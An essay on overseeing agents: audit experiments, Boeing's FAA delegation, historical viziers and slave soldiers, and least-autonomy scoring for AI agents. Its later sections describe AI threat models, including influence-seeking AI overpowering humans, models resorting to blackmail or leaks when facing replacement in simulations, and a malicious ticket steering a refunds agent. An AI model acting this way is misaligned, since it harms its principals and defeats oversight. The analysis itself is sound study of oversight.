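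Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for a visit. Olken estimated that an audit cost $335 and prevented about $468 of theft.

The villagers' meetings had a much smaller effect. Invitations brought in about 15 more people, an increase of about 40%, and made it more likely that someone would raise a corruption-related problem. But missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which Olken could not distinguish from no change.

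That average combines very different results for wages and materials. Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the analysis, but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the budget. Officials could steal wages by asking villagers to work for nothing and then billing the programme for their labour. A worker who discovered this at a meeting might get his money back, whereas the loss from missing gravel was spread thinly across the village, and each person could leave it to someone else to complain.

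Olken found some support for this explanation. Villagers' suspicions of corruption matched the overpricing of materials better than they matched missing wages, so villagers seem to have had information about materials. The invitations also protected wages less where more workers came from other villages and could not attend. Neither comparison was randomised, and Olken called the evidence suggestive. It is consistent with Will's prediction that insiders will investigate harder when they expect to gain from what they find.

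Government auditors examined receipts and roadworks but not who got the jobs. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in unaudited ones. Across all households surveyed, the average was 30%. Olken thought it more likely that officials had switched to a form of corruption that the auditors didn't look for than that they had hired relatives for their reliability.

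Olken assigned both the audits and the invitations at random, so these results are causal, but they come from a single round of road-building. He noted that villages might learn to bribe auditors they met repeatedly, and suggested rotating the auditors. The experiment also compared two particular programmes, and the villagers were unpaid, untrained and present for a few meetings, so their weak results may not generalise to a professional inside team.

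### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Some of Boeing's own professionals worked on behalf of its regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has to certify a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Good Morning America reported that the FAA delegates part of this work to manufacturers under a programme mandated by Congress. At Boeing, "authorised representatives" did this work. AirInsight quoted a congressional description of them as Boeing employees with special permission to represent the FAA's interests and to check, on its behalf, whether systems and designs met its requirements.

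A representative therefore had two principals. The FAA granted their authority and Boeing paid their salary, and a Boeing vice-president was the programme's lead administrator within the company. The arrangement is practical because an engineer at the manufacturer can notice a fault while colleagues are still working on the design. It also resembles a company asking one of its engineers to approve their own team's coding agent on behalf of its customers.

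Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The most detailed congressional account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation that included five hearings, about two dozen official interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

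The committee's report cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure" (The New Daily, 2020). The committee also documented several cases in which representatives failed to give the FAA important information about the aircraft. In some of these cases, according to Business Jet Traveler, a representative raised concerns within Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not make adequate design changes.

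In those cases, someone inside had noticed the problem and thought it serious enough to mention. The failure was in reporting, where the representative's two principals had different interests. If a concern reached only Boeing, Boeing alone decided whether it justified the cost of a redesign.

The problem extended beyond the MAX. The Senate Commerce Committee described an employee named Kucera, who had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing General Electric engines to pass the same tests. He said this would cross a line. At the time of the Senate document, the FAA office overseeing Boeing was investigating continued undue pressure within the delegation programme.

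The FAA's own staff did not provide a reliable outside check either, so having the FAA do all the work itself would not necessarily have solved the problem. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reported the House committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The committee called this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. The experts who objected worked for the state, as an advocate of external oversight would want, but their managers still sided with the company.

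The FAA later took back a different delegated power, the right to issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs. It stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems. In September 2025 the FAA announced that it would partly return this power, with its inspectors and Boeing issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The certificates depend on inspecting individual aircraft, whereas the 2016 concerns were about the design, so the partial return does not show that the earlier conflict of interest has gone away.

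The House report is weaker evidence about causes than either experiment. The committee started from two disasters and had no set of similar aircraft that the FAA had certified without Boeing's help, so its findings cannot establish how many faults the representatives caught, or whether FAA staff would have caught the ones they missed. The survey shows how employees perceived their situation but does not show that pressure altered a particular decision. Another reason for caution is that the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that the regulations needed repair if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

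### Internal auditors and management misconduct

Research on internal audit departments gives some reason to think that people on a company's payroll can check it effectively, though Boeing's experience might suggest otherwise. These departments examine a company's accounts and controls, and they are supposed to help the audit committee, a group of board members, monitor senior managers.

Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, examined whether companies with better internal audit departments had less misconduct by managers, including financial reporting fraud, bribery and misleading disclosures. He based his definition of quality on the criteria of professional standard-setters. In the version published in *The Accounting Review*, Ege (2015) used non-public data to combine several indicators of quality into one measure. Companies with higher-quality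 departments were less likely to have management misconduct. The association remained after he allowed for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor, and also when he allowed for the quality of internal controls.

Those adjustments make it less likely that the internal department was credited with other overseers' work, since a well-governed company is likely to have a good outside auditor as well as a good internal one. They cannot rule out every other explanation. Honest executives may be more willing to pay for a strong audit department, in which case their honesty would explain both the department and the lack of misconduct. Detection could bias the comparison in the other direction, because researchers can only count wrongdoing that somebody has discovered. If strong departments bring more of it to light, they may look less effective than they are.

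Ege's result is a correlation, so it is consistent with inside oversight deterring misconduct but doesn't prove that it does. It also gives no reason to replace outside auditors, whose quality he held constant. But it makes it hard to argue that internal auditors are useless simply because the company employs them.

Having an internal audit department also does not guarantee that it is a good one. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015) reports that NASDAQ proposed in 2013 that every company listed on it should have an internal audit function. Such a rule could ensure that the department existed without ensuring its independence or competence, whose "joint importance" the study's subtitle stresses. Ege noted that regulators neither enforced the quality of internal audit nor required companies to disclose it, although they imposed requirements on boards and external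 auditors.

### What differed besides location

The table compares the overseers on four points that the words "inside" and "outside" leave open.

| Overseer | Who chose it | Who paid it | Who rechecked its work | What could follow a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, usual system | The factory | The factory | Almost nobody | Penalties for the factory, and lost business for the auditor |
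| Gujarat auditors, reformed system | Researchers, by lottery | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Penalties for the factory, with no loss of fees for the auditor |
| Indonesian government auditors | The state | Not the village | Nobody, as part of the audit | A public reading, and very rarely prosecution |
| Indonesian villagers | Researchers, who added to the village head's invitations | Nobody | Nobody | Questions at a meeting, or a delayed payment |
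| Boeing's representatives | Boeing and the FAA | Boeing | The FAA, inadequately according to the House committee | Boeing could keep the concern to itself |
| Internal audit departments | The company | The company | No regulator enforced their quality | A report to the audit committee |

The best evidence on the effect of **who chooses the overseer** comes from the Indonesian experiment. Olken randomly varied how the invitations and comment forms reached the villagers. In some villages schoolchildren took them home, and in others the neighbourhood heads, who had ties to the village government, handed them out. Comment forms sent through the schools reduced missing spending by five to nine percentage points, although not every estimate was statistically significant. Forms sent through the neighbourhood heads had no measurable effect, and the responses were more favourable to the project even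 though more money was missing. The heads appear to have given the forms to people who were likely to comment kindly on the road. The questions and drop boxes were the same, so the main difference was who selected the people answering.

The Gujarat result is causal, but it doesn't separate the effect of **who pays** from the effects of the rest of the package. Duflo and colleagues cited two studies of credit rating agencies that help fill this gap, though neither is an experiment. Rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay, and many charge the borrower for the assessment. Strobl and Xia compared one such agency with another that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams' ratings of complex bundles of debt within a single agency, and found that the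 internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business side.

However, paying auditors through somebody else is unusual. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues said that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every third-party audit market they knew of.

Rechecking probably mattered in its own right, but the evidence is less firm. In the reformed Gujarat system, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. It had been falling until then, and nothing similar happened under the usual system. The timing suggests that rewarding accuracy made auditors more honest, but everyone in the reformed group started the new scheme at once, so another change at the start of the year could in principle explain the rise. Tentative evidence from the usual system also suggests that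 auditors reported more accurately after their work had recently been rechecked, apparently because they realised it might be checked again.

Gujarat's regulator used its harshest measures mainly against the worst polluters, which helps to explain which factories cleaned up. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off electricity. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, under 10% were. Factories far over the limit therefore had a good reason to spend money on treatment, while those slightly over it had little to fear from an honest audit.

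In Indonesia, government auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly procedural faults such as a badly kept ledger, a missing receipt or an irregular tender. These findings were embarrassing but rarely gave prosecutors evidence they could use, which may be why nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The audits had the greatest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. The auditors had no extra power in those villages, but the people who heard their findings would soon be able to vote. Olken's estimate of missing spending there fell to about 6%, though he did not assign the election dates at random.

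## Should a principal weaken the agent to keep exclusive access?

The auditors in Gujarat and Indonesia checked people whose powers stayed the same. The village teams in Olken's study controlled the road money whether or not they expected an audit. A principal who doubts that overseers will catch enough wrongdoing can instead give the agent less to misuse. For example, the Indonesian programme could have sent gravel instead of money, but it knew little about the villages and might have sent the wrong amount.

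Anyone who can use or guard a resource can also misuse it. A coding agent that can deploy a bug fix can also deploy a bug, and a night watchman with a full set of keys can let burglars in. The principal can weaken the agent by reducing its abilities or permissions and accept that it will do less useful work, or keep the agent strong and rely on oversight.

### Keeping a resource private, and keeping an agent private

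A company has exclusive access to a resource when nobody else can reach it, so giving an agent any permission to reach it ends that exclusivity, however weak the agent is. Weakening the agent only limits what the company can lose. For example, an agent that can read ten invoices at a time and can't send files anywhere still has access to the company's records, but it can't copy 40,000 of them to a rented machine.

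Exclusive access to an agent means that only the principal can use or inspect it. For example, a bank that builds its own fraud-detection agent and runs it on its own computers has exclusive access, even if the agent has permission to read every account. The bank gives up exclusive use if it sells the agent to other banks, and exclusive inspection if it lets an outside evaluator examine the agent.

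A principal who worries about a resource has a reason to weaken the agent. Exclusive access to the agent reduces that need, because an agent that strangers can't reach doesn't have to be safe for them to use. But exclusive access also shuts out external overseers, so a company has to give up some of that exclusivity if it wants independent people to look at what the agent does.

### Why better information may not be enough

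Most of the models of inside and outside monitors treat control as a problem of information. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2020), in *Competence versus control*, argue that power is the more fundamental problem. They study governments and other bodies that work through intermediaries. An intermediary is useful because it has expertise, credibility, legitimacy or the capacity to get things done. These also give it leverage over whoever depends on it, because it can withhold the benefits or cause trouble. Tight control reduces this leverage, but it also reduces the competence that made the intermediary useful. They call this trade-off between competence and control the governor's dilemma.

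Better information doesn't remove the leverage an agent has when it is expensive to replace. Suppose only one contractor understands a company's payment system. The company records everything he does and discovers that he overcharges by $50,000 a year. Replacing him would cost $300,000, which would take six years to recover, so the company keeps paying him. More monitoring wouldn't help, because the company already knows what he is doing. A second contractor who knows the system, or a simpler system, would help, but the company would have to pay for either.

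Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply the idea to public agencies that delegate work to AI. One of their concerns is that agencies become dependent on the AI, because as they cut the staff who used to do the work, they lose the expertise needed to take it back. An agency could have complete logs of a benefits system's decisions and still be unable to switch the system off because nobody is left who can process the claims.

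Still, information often helps a great deal. In Gujarat, accurate pollution readings led the dirtiest factories to clean up. The regulator could close a factory and did not need any particular factory in order to do its job. Abbott and colleagues' argument applies most strongly where the principal can't do without the agent. A company can limit that dependence before it delegates anything, for instance by keeping two suppliers.

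### The clever vizier

In *Dictators and their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin (2011) explain why a ruler might deliberately appoint a mediocre vizier (chief minister). Gehlbach, a political scientist, credits them with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In their model, a competent vizier is better at telling potential plotters apart. This skill helps the ruler know which enemies to fear, but it is dangerous because it equally helps the vizier decide which enemy to join.

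Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plotter asks for the vizier's help and that half of all plots would succeed with it. The vizier gains 100 by joining a successful plot, loses 200 by joining a failed one, and gains 20 by staying loyal. A vizier who can't tell which plots will succeed would lose 50 on average by joining, so he always stays loyal. A vizier who judges plots perfectly joins only those that will succeed, so he overthrows the ruler half the time.

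Between these extremes, let p be the probability that the vizier judges a plot correctly. He joins a plot that looks sound if

100p − 200(1 − p) > 20

which holds when p is above about 0.73. The ruler can therefore employ a moderately able vizier without much worry. Raising the penalty for a failed plot from 200 to 500 moves the limit to 0.87, but no penalty makes the perfect judge safe, because he only ever joins plots that leave nobody in a position to punish him. Egorov and Sonin make this point in general terms: a dictator's punishments depend on the dictator's own survival.

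They also found that weak and vulnerable rulers are especially inclined to choose mediocre viziers. In the example, suppose 70% of plots against a weak ruler would succeed. With the original penalty, a vizier who is right just 54% of the time is already a threat, so this ruler needs one whose judgment is little better than a coin toss.

*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), written by one of the model's two creators, calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates. Other models identify different sources of danger. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) has the subordinate choose how loyal to be and links that choice to what he could get elsewhere. Gehlbach and two co-authors are working on a model in which the agent can try to become the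 principal through a palace or military coup.

### Servants whom rulers weakened in one respect

Court eunuchs offer a historical test because their masters weakened them in one respect and left their other abilities intact. Many were enslaved foreigners whom traders had castrated as boys, and a large proportion of the boys died from the operation. Rulers admitted the survivors to places closed to other men.

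Xenophon's *Cyropaedia*, a partly fictional life of the Persian king Cyrus, sets out the supposed advantages of using eunuchs as guards. Cyrus has taken Babylon, a hostile city, and needs protection when he is easiest to kill, such as at meals, in the bath and in bed. He thinks that men with wives and children will love them more than they love him, whereas eunuchs have no such ties and need a powerful patron because other people despise them. He also denies that eunuchs are weaklings, comparing them with vicious horses that stop biting once gelded but can still go to war.

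On this account, the ruler avoids Egorov and Sonin's problem of having to hire a fool. He can hire an able man who has no family to enrich and, in Zakharov's terms, very poor outside options.

Lenfant (2021), in *Eunuchs as Guardians of Women in Achaemenid Persia*, disputes the common view that Persian eunuchs guarded the harem. Almost all the evidence comes from Greek authors, and Lenfant found that the eunuchs in their texts mostly serve men and are not given the job of guarding women. A eunuch who guarded a bed was more likely to be guarding the king's. She argues that modern scholars projected a later image of "the Orient" back onto ancient Persia.

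Castration may have removed one motive for betrayal, but eunuch guards still had access to the king, so anyone who wanted him dead had a good reason to approach them. According to Greek accounts that Lenfant collects, Xerxes died in his bedroom with the complicity of the eunuch in charge of it. In Ctesias' version of an earlier coup, the conspirators got into the palace with the help of Bagapates, a eunuch who held all the keys. But when conspirators planned to kill Artaxerxes II in his sleep, a eunuch gave them away. Nobody can calculate a rate of betrayal from these stories, because Greek authors recorded the plots and not the nights when nothing happened.

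The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled from Iraq, used eunuchs to guard the harem. Kennedy (2017), in *Muʾnis al-Muẓaffar*, describes how ninth-century palaces grew into enclosed complexes like small towns, with harem areas that male visitors could not enter. The gatekeepers gained power, and they were often eunuchs because only eunuchs could mediate between the caliph's household and the outside world.

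El Cheikh's *Servants at the Gate* (2005) gives an example from the reign of al-Muqtadir, caliph from 908 to 932. A dismissed vizier came to the palace and asked the eunuch Muflih to take a request to the caliph. Muflih promised to deliver it, then used the opportunity to disparage him. People who wanted favours bribed Muflih, and he acquired a large estate. As a eunuch, he could not father a rival dynasty in the harem, but he could still misuse his position because he controlled what the caliph heard.

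Mu'nis, who commanded al-Muqtadir's army, had different permissions. He could not enter the harem, but he could march troops into Baghdad. Early in the reign he defended the caliph against a coup. In 929, after hearing rumours that he was about to lose his command, he deposed the caliph, but loyal infantry soon restored him. Mu'nis marched on the city again in 932, and al-Muqtadir died in the fighting. The next caliph had Mu'nis killed within a year.

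Keeping Mu'nis out of the harem protected only the harem. His career fits Abbott and colleagues' argument well. He was dangerous because he won campaigns, and the caliph, al-Muqtadir, needed someone who could win them. Al-Muqtadir had plenty of information about him by 932.

Historians disagree about how far some of these men had been weakened. The Born Eunuchs Library, a website, reproduces a passage arguing that Mu'nis' epithet, "the emasculated", was a popular nickname that distinguished him from a namesake, and that scholars have taken it too literally. The notes to Medieval Slavery's *The Twenty-Eighth Example* say that the degree of mutilation enslaved eunuchs suffered is unknown, but that they are known to have had free access to homes and to women. Castration also did not always prevent family ambition. *Celibate and Childless Men in Power*, a Routledge collection of historical studies,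 includes a chapter on eunuch military dynasties titled "Celibate, But Not Childless".

### The Mamluks

Rulers sought loyalty from the Mamluks without weakening them physically. They bought boys from outside the Islamic world, many of them Turks from the steppe, converted them to Islam, trained them as cavalry and usually freed them. The boys lost their families and homelands, but their masters wanted them as strong as possible.

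Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, built up a large regiment of Mamluks in the 1240s. Early in 1250, shortly after his death, they helped defeat a crusading army under the king of France. A few months later they killed Ayyub's son and heir. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

This case is harder to explain with Egorov and Sonin's model than with Abbott and colleagues' argument. The regiment needed no special skill at judging other people's plots, because it was strong enough to carry out its own. Everyone could also see how strong it was, so a better spy in the barracks might have warned the heir but would not have given him another army. The closest match is Gehlbach's agent who tries to become the principal.

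In the usual account, Mamluks' sons could not inherit their fathers' positions, which kept each generation dependent on its master. The rule was looser for sultans, and descendants of the sultan Qalawun held the throne for most of the century after 1279.

The cases of eunuchs and slave soldiers suggest that the form of weakening has to match the harm the ruler wants to prevent. Employing eunuchs made sense for rulers who feared rival heirs, since eunuchs could not father children, but a ruler who feared a coup needed to limit his servants' control over the keys and the troops. The historical evidence can't settle whether weakening servants helped overall. Rulers used both groups for centuries, presumably because they often served well, and we can't know how al-Muqtadir's reign would have gone with an ordinary nobleman in charge of the army.

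### How good does oversight have to be?

Invented figures can illustrate the cost of weakening an agent. Suppose a full-strength agent does work worth $100,000 a year and has a 2% annual chance of misuse that costs $5 million. A weakened version does work worth $60,000 a year and has the same chance of misuse, but can only do $1 million of damage. Average annual losses are therefore $100,000 for the full-strength agent and $20,000 for the weakened one. With no oversight, the full-strength agent is worth nothing on average, and the weakened one is worth $40,000 a year.

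Now suppose that an overseer prevents a share s of the misuse, whichever agent the company uses:

full agent: 100 − 100(1 − s) = 100s

weakened agent: 60 − 20(1 − s) = 40 + 20s

| Share of misuse prevented | Full agent | Weakened agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 25% | 25 | 45 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 75% | 75 | 55 |
| 90% | 90 | 58 |

The full agent is better only if oversight prevents more than half of the misuse. The general rule is

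threshold = 1 − (extra value of work ÷ extra average loss)

which here is 1 − 40 ÷ 80, or one half.

The threshold depends heavily on the chance of misuse, which is the number a company is least likely to know about a new agent. If the chance is 1%, the threshold is zero and the company should use the full agent even without oversight. If it is 4%, oversight has to prevent 75% of misuse. A company that can't tell 1% from 4% therefore doesn't know whether using the full agent requires oversight.

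If the company would watch both agents equally closely, the cost of oversight doesn't affect which one it should choose. If it would watch only the full agent, at a cost of 20, the full agent is better only if 100s − 20 > 40, so the overseer must prevent more than 60%.

The calculation also assumes that the company is indifferent to risk. At the threshold of one half, the two agents are equally good on average, but the full agent still leaves a 1% chance each year of losing $5 million. A company with $3 million in the bank might reasonably prefer the weakened agent. The calculation counts only the company's own losses, too. If customers lose the same amount in every incident, including their losses raises the threshold from one half to three quarters, so a company that ignores them will switch to the full agent too early.

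Finally, weakening the agent might make accidents more likely. A less able agent may misread an instruction and delete the wrong folder. If the weakened agent had a 4% chance of causing its 1,000 loss, the threshold would fall to one third. The principal therefore has to test whether an agent with fewer abilities is safer, whereas removing permissions at least reduces the number of things the agent can break.

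### Least privilege and least autonomy

Least privilege, a principle from the 1970s that limits a program to what its task needs, is the standard way to weaken an agent without making it less capable. At its best, it removes only access the agent doesn't need, so the principal loses almost nothing. The coding agent in the invoice case didn't need real customer invoices, so a narrower permission would have prevented the leak with no loss of useful work.

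Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that the rule is no longer sufficient when agents can combine what they are allowed to do. He gives two reasons. An agent without access to sensitive data may have authority to approve someone else's access, much as Muflih could not appoint a vizier but could influence who reached the caliph. An agent's reach may also depend on what it can get other agents to do. A review that checks permissions one at a time can approve them all and miss both problems.

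Parisel's alternative, least autonomy, asks what authority an agent would have if its permissions combined with those of every agent it could influence. To work this out, he arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the root, departments below it and individual files and systems at the ends of the branches. The distance between two different resources depends on D, the depth of the smallest unit that contains both:

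distance = 2^−(2D + 1)

If one resource is in finance and the other in engineering, the smallest unit containing both is the company, so D is 0 and the distance is ½. Two systems in the engineering department have a D of 1 and a distance of ⅛. Parisel then multiplies the distance by a number between 1 and 2 that reflects how sensitive the resources are. Each level down the tree divides the distance by four, so even the most sensitive pair within one department scores lower than any pair that spans two departments.

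The next step is to find which agents can influence others. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel assumes that messages carry influence both ways, because a sub-agent's reply can contain malicious instructions for the agent that gave it the job. He counts a link as serious when the greatest distance between the two agents' relevant permissions reaches a threshold the company chooses.

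Suppose the invoicing company's coding agent can write to a queue of support tickets in the engineering department. A refunds agent reads that queue and checks customers' accounts in finance before paying refunds. The coding agent has no permissions in finance, but the span between engineering and finance is ½, and if customer accounts have a sensitivity multiplier of 1.75, the score is 0.875. That exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the company would treat the coding agent's effective reach as including whatever the refunds agent can do. A badly worded or malicious ticket might lead to a payment. The company could require a person to approve refunds that come from the queue, or stop the refunds agent from reading it.

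Parisel presents the method as a supplement to ordinary access control, and its scores as a measure of exposure. A high score doesn't show that any data moved or that one agent can command another. The choice of threshold matters because a low one marks so many links as serious that staff may stop looking at them, while a high one misses some serious links. The paper applies the method to an illustrative company and doesn't report how many real incidents it would have prevented. Its main practical lesson is that a company may have to weaken the connections between agents even after weakening each agent separately.

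### A restricted model for most users, the full one for a few

A company that supplies AI models to others has little say over their permissions, because those belong to the systems of the company using the model. The supplier can, however, limit what the model itself will do. In 2026 the leading suppliers began offering a restricted model widely and the full model to a few users.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen the group, and to loosen the safeguards for it, through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic similarly offers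 Claude Fable 5.1 widely but limits Claude Mythos 5.1 to a few users.

A supplier that restricts one kind of request is trying to remove the dangerous part of the model and keep the rest, as Cyrus hoped to do with his guards. If the model refuses to break into servers, a customer who wants help with invoices loses nothing, but a hospital's security team loses some legitimate help, because finding a flaw to repair it looks very much like finding one to exploit it.

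Offering two versions can be better than offering either alone, because some customers have better oversight than others. Suppose, using the figures from the worked example, that a supplier has 100 customers. Ten have overseers who would prevent 80% of misuse, and the other 90 have overseers who would prevent only 20%.

| Who gets the full agent | Total value |
|---|---|
| All 100 customers | 2,600 |
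| Nobody | 4,520 |
| The ten with good overseers | 4,760 |
| Ten with poor overseers, by mistake | 4,280 |

Picking the right ten customers gains 240, and picking the wrong ten loses the same amount, so the arrangement's value depends on how well the supplier judges its customers. If the supplier chooses them by how much they pay or how well it knows their executives, it might do better to restrict everyone.

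### Security and the concentration of power

The security case for keeping a powerful agent exclusive is that each additional holder could lose control of it. Suppose each organisation with the full agent has an independent 1% chance a year of letting an unauthorised party obtain it. The chance of at least one such loss in a year is then about 5% with five organisations and about 39% with fifty. A stolen copy is also much harder to deal with than a stolen password, because the owner can't revoke it and the thief can try to remove any restrictions on it.

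Outside inspectors increase the number of people with access, so the same reasoning applies to them. A company that refuses inspection for security reasons may sincerely believe those reasons and also welcome an excuse to avoid being inspected.

However, exclusive access concentrates power, since it protects the agent from everyone except the principal. If only a handful of organisations have an agent that can find weaknesses in other people's software, everyone else depends on those organisations' restraint and on the supplier's choice of who gets access. People without access can't use the agent to defend themselves or to check the supplier's claims about it. Egorov and Sonin analyse how a dictator can keep his post, but his subjects might prefer the vizier to have a little more leverage.

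Some evidence suggests that people mind losing control even when they get something in return. Wuttke and colleagues ran a survey experiment in the United Kingdom about AI in tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Trust and sense of control both fell sharply when the descriptions highlighted decisions that officials could not assess, reverse or let citizens challenge. The experiment measured opinions about government services, not the power of AI companies, so it supports the objection only in part.

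The objection makes a stronger case for treating use and inspection separately than for giving everyone the full agent. Wide release would spread the power, but it would also let many more people take the 2% chance of a very large loss, most of them with weaker overseers. A supplier could instead limit who can direct the full agent and still let independent people test it, read the records of what it has done and see who has been using it. This would raise the risk of a leak much less than letting those people take a copy away, though it is hard to say how much they need to see.

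Inspection would also have to cover how the supplier chooses users. When the Abbasid caliphs shut themselves inside their palaces and became harder to reach, the men at the gate became rich. The employees who decide which customers get the full version of a model are in a similar position, and a supplier that checks only what customers do with the agent will not notice if one of those employees takes bribes.

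## Do principal-agent arguments still hold when the agent is an AI?

When a supplier decides who may use its strongest AI model, it is guessing how well each customer could supervise that model. Economists have studied supervision for half a century, but their theories treat the agents as people. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether that work is relevant to very capable AI.

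### Hanson, Christiano and agency rents

Christiano described two ways in which humans might gradually lose control of their future. In one, AI systems get better at pursuing measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as a high satisfaction score in place of satisfied customers. In the other, some systems come to seek influence and may end up in violent conflict with people. Hanson replied that these are agency problems, and that the large literature on such problems has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch who hires people to manage the kingdom, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable agents.

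The argument depended on agency rents. An agency rent is the extra an agent gets, beyond the minimum that would make it do the job, because the principal can't fully observe its actions or costs. In the bribery example, the contractor collected a rent of $1,000 whenever the company paid him $1,000 for a job that cost him nothing. Hanson thought Christiano was predicting that rents like this would grow until people were far worse off than if they had never used AI.

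Christiano doesn't think his scenario needs unusually large agency rents. AI systems might take an ordinary amount from each job and only later use what they have accumulated to outweigh humans. Economic models cover the first step but not the second. Similarly, an employee who pads his expenses is collecting an agency rent, but that term doesn't cover his using the money to buy a gun and shoot his employer.

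On that reading, the literature neither supports nor refutes Christiano. It can help estimate the size of the rents, which should rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, and fall if agents compete, which they may do fiercely because copying a program is so cheap. It is much less useful for studying accidents, in which an agent does something catastrophic that its principal never considered, because nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Models in which the agent reasons better than the principal are also rare, and an extensive search with help from specialists in contract theory found two.

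Hanson replied that critics can accuse any theory of unrealistic assumptions, and that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show it. But if economists have hardly ever modelled an agent much smarter than its principal, their failure to find a problem with such agents is weak evidence that there isn't one.

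In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong took up the example of the child monarch. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his "protector", Richard III. The Empress Dowager Cixi, as regent, put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists seldom deal with such cases because they study settings where institutions punish flagrant betrayal. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on whether institutions or rivals could punish a powerful AI agent.

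Readers of the essay pointed out that a list of deposed monarchs leaves out the ones who kept their thrones. If advisers depose child monarchs no more often than adult ones, the gap in ability may not be what makes advisers dangerous. But the average rate of betrayal may not matter much if a single powerful AI could do enormous harm by betraying its principal.

Armstrong's examples show that the assumption can fail, but not how often it does. It seems safe enough for an ordinary coding agent, because the company can revoke the agent's token and a court can fine the company. It becomes less safe as agents become harder to stop. It is also unclear what a contract with an AI would be, since nobody is likely to sue a program. Developers instead try to shape the program's goals, and if they succeed, enforcement is unnecessary.

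### Does an AI agent have interests of its own?

Human agents cause trouble mainly because they want things their principals don't. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents also have goals that differ from their principals'. The legal scholars who once ruled this out, including one who remarked that computers do not embezzle, had much simpler programs in mind.

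Kolt adds that an agent can fail its user without being selfish. Private companies build the most advanced agents, and an agent might serve its developer's interests over a customer's by using the customer's confidential information for marketing or to train a new model the customer never asked for. Often there is no conflict of interest and the agent isn't good enough, like a customer-service agent that gets the company's policy wrong when a question is unfamiliar. A bonus that would motivate a lazy employee can't fix that error, because the agent doesn't know the policy.

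Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept the vocabulary of principal-agent theory but deny that an AI agent has interests that the principal must align through incentives. In their account, principals still authorise some actions and not others, ask for reports and set limits. They replace diverging interests with misalignment and behavioural drift, meaning that the agent may have inherited or developed dispositions that depart from what the principal intended.

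Their main example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. Suppose it begins turning down students who ask for meetings because it has learned to treat short requests from junior people as unimportant. The agent gains nothing by this, so the research leader can't correct it by changing its incentives. She has to notice the pattern and make her priorities explicit.

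Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, take nearly the opposite view. They consider systems in which a supervising agent divides a job among other agents and combines their answers, so the principal may itself be an AI. They argue that the theory applies in full if the agents have private information and goals that conflict with the supervisor's. As evidence of conflicting goals, they cite simulations in which models facing replacement sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information. Those simulations deliberately put the models under threat, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not that it is common in an ordinary office.

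Rauba and colleagues also answer the objection that language models are not the rational actors of economic theory. They argue that the assumption of rationality may suit models better than people, because developers explicitly train models to optimise an objective. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, are more doubtful. They note that developers generally don't build in rationality, and that an agent may behave differently when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning or adds distracting text. They also point out that an agency relationship requires the consent of both sides, which current AI agents can't authentically give.

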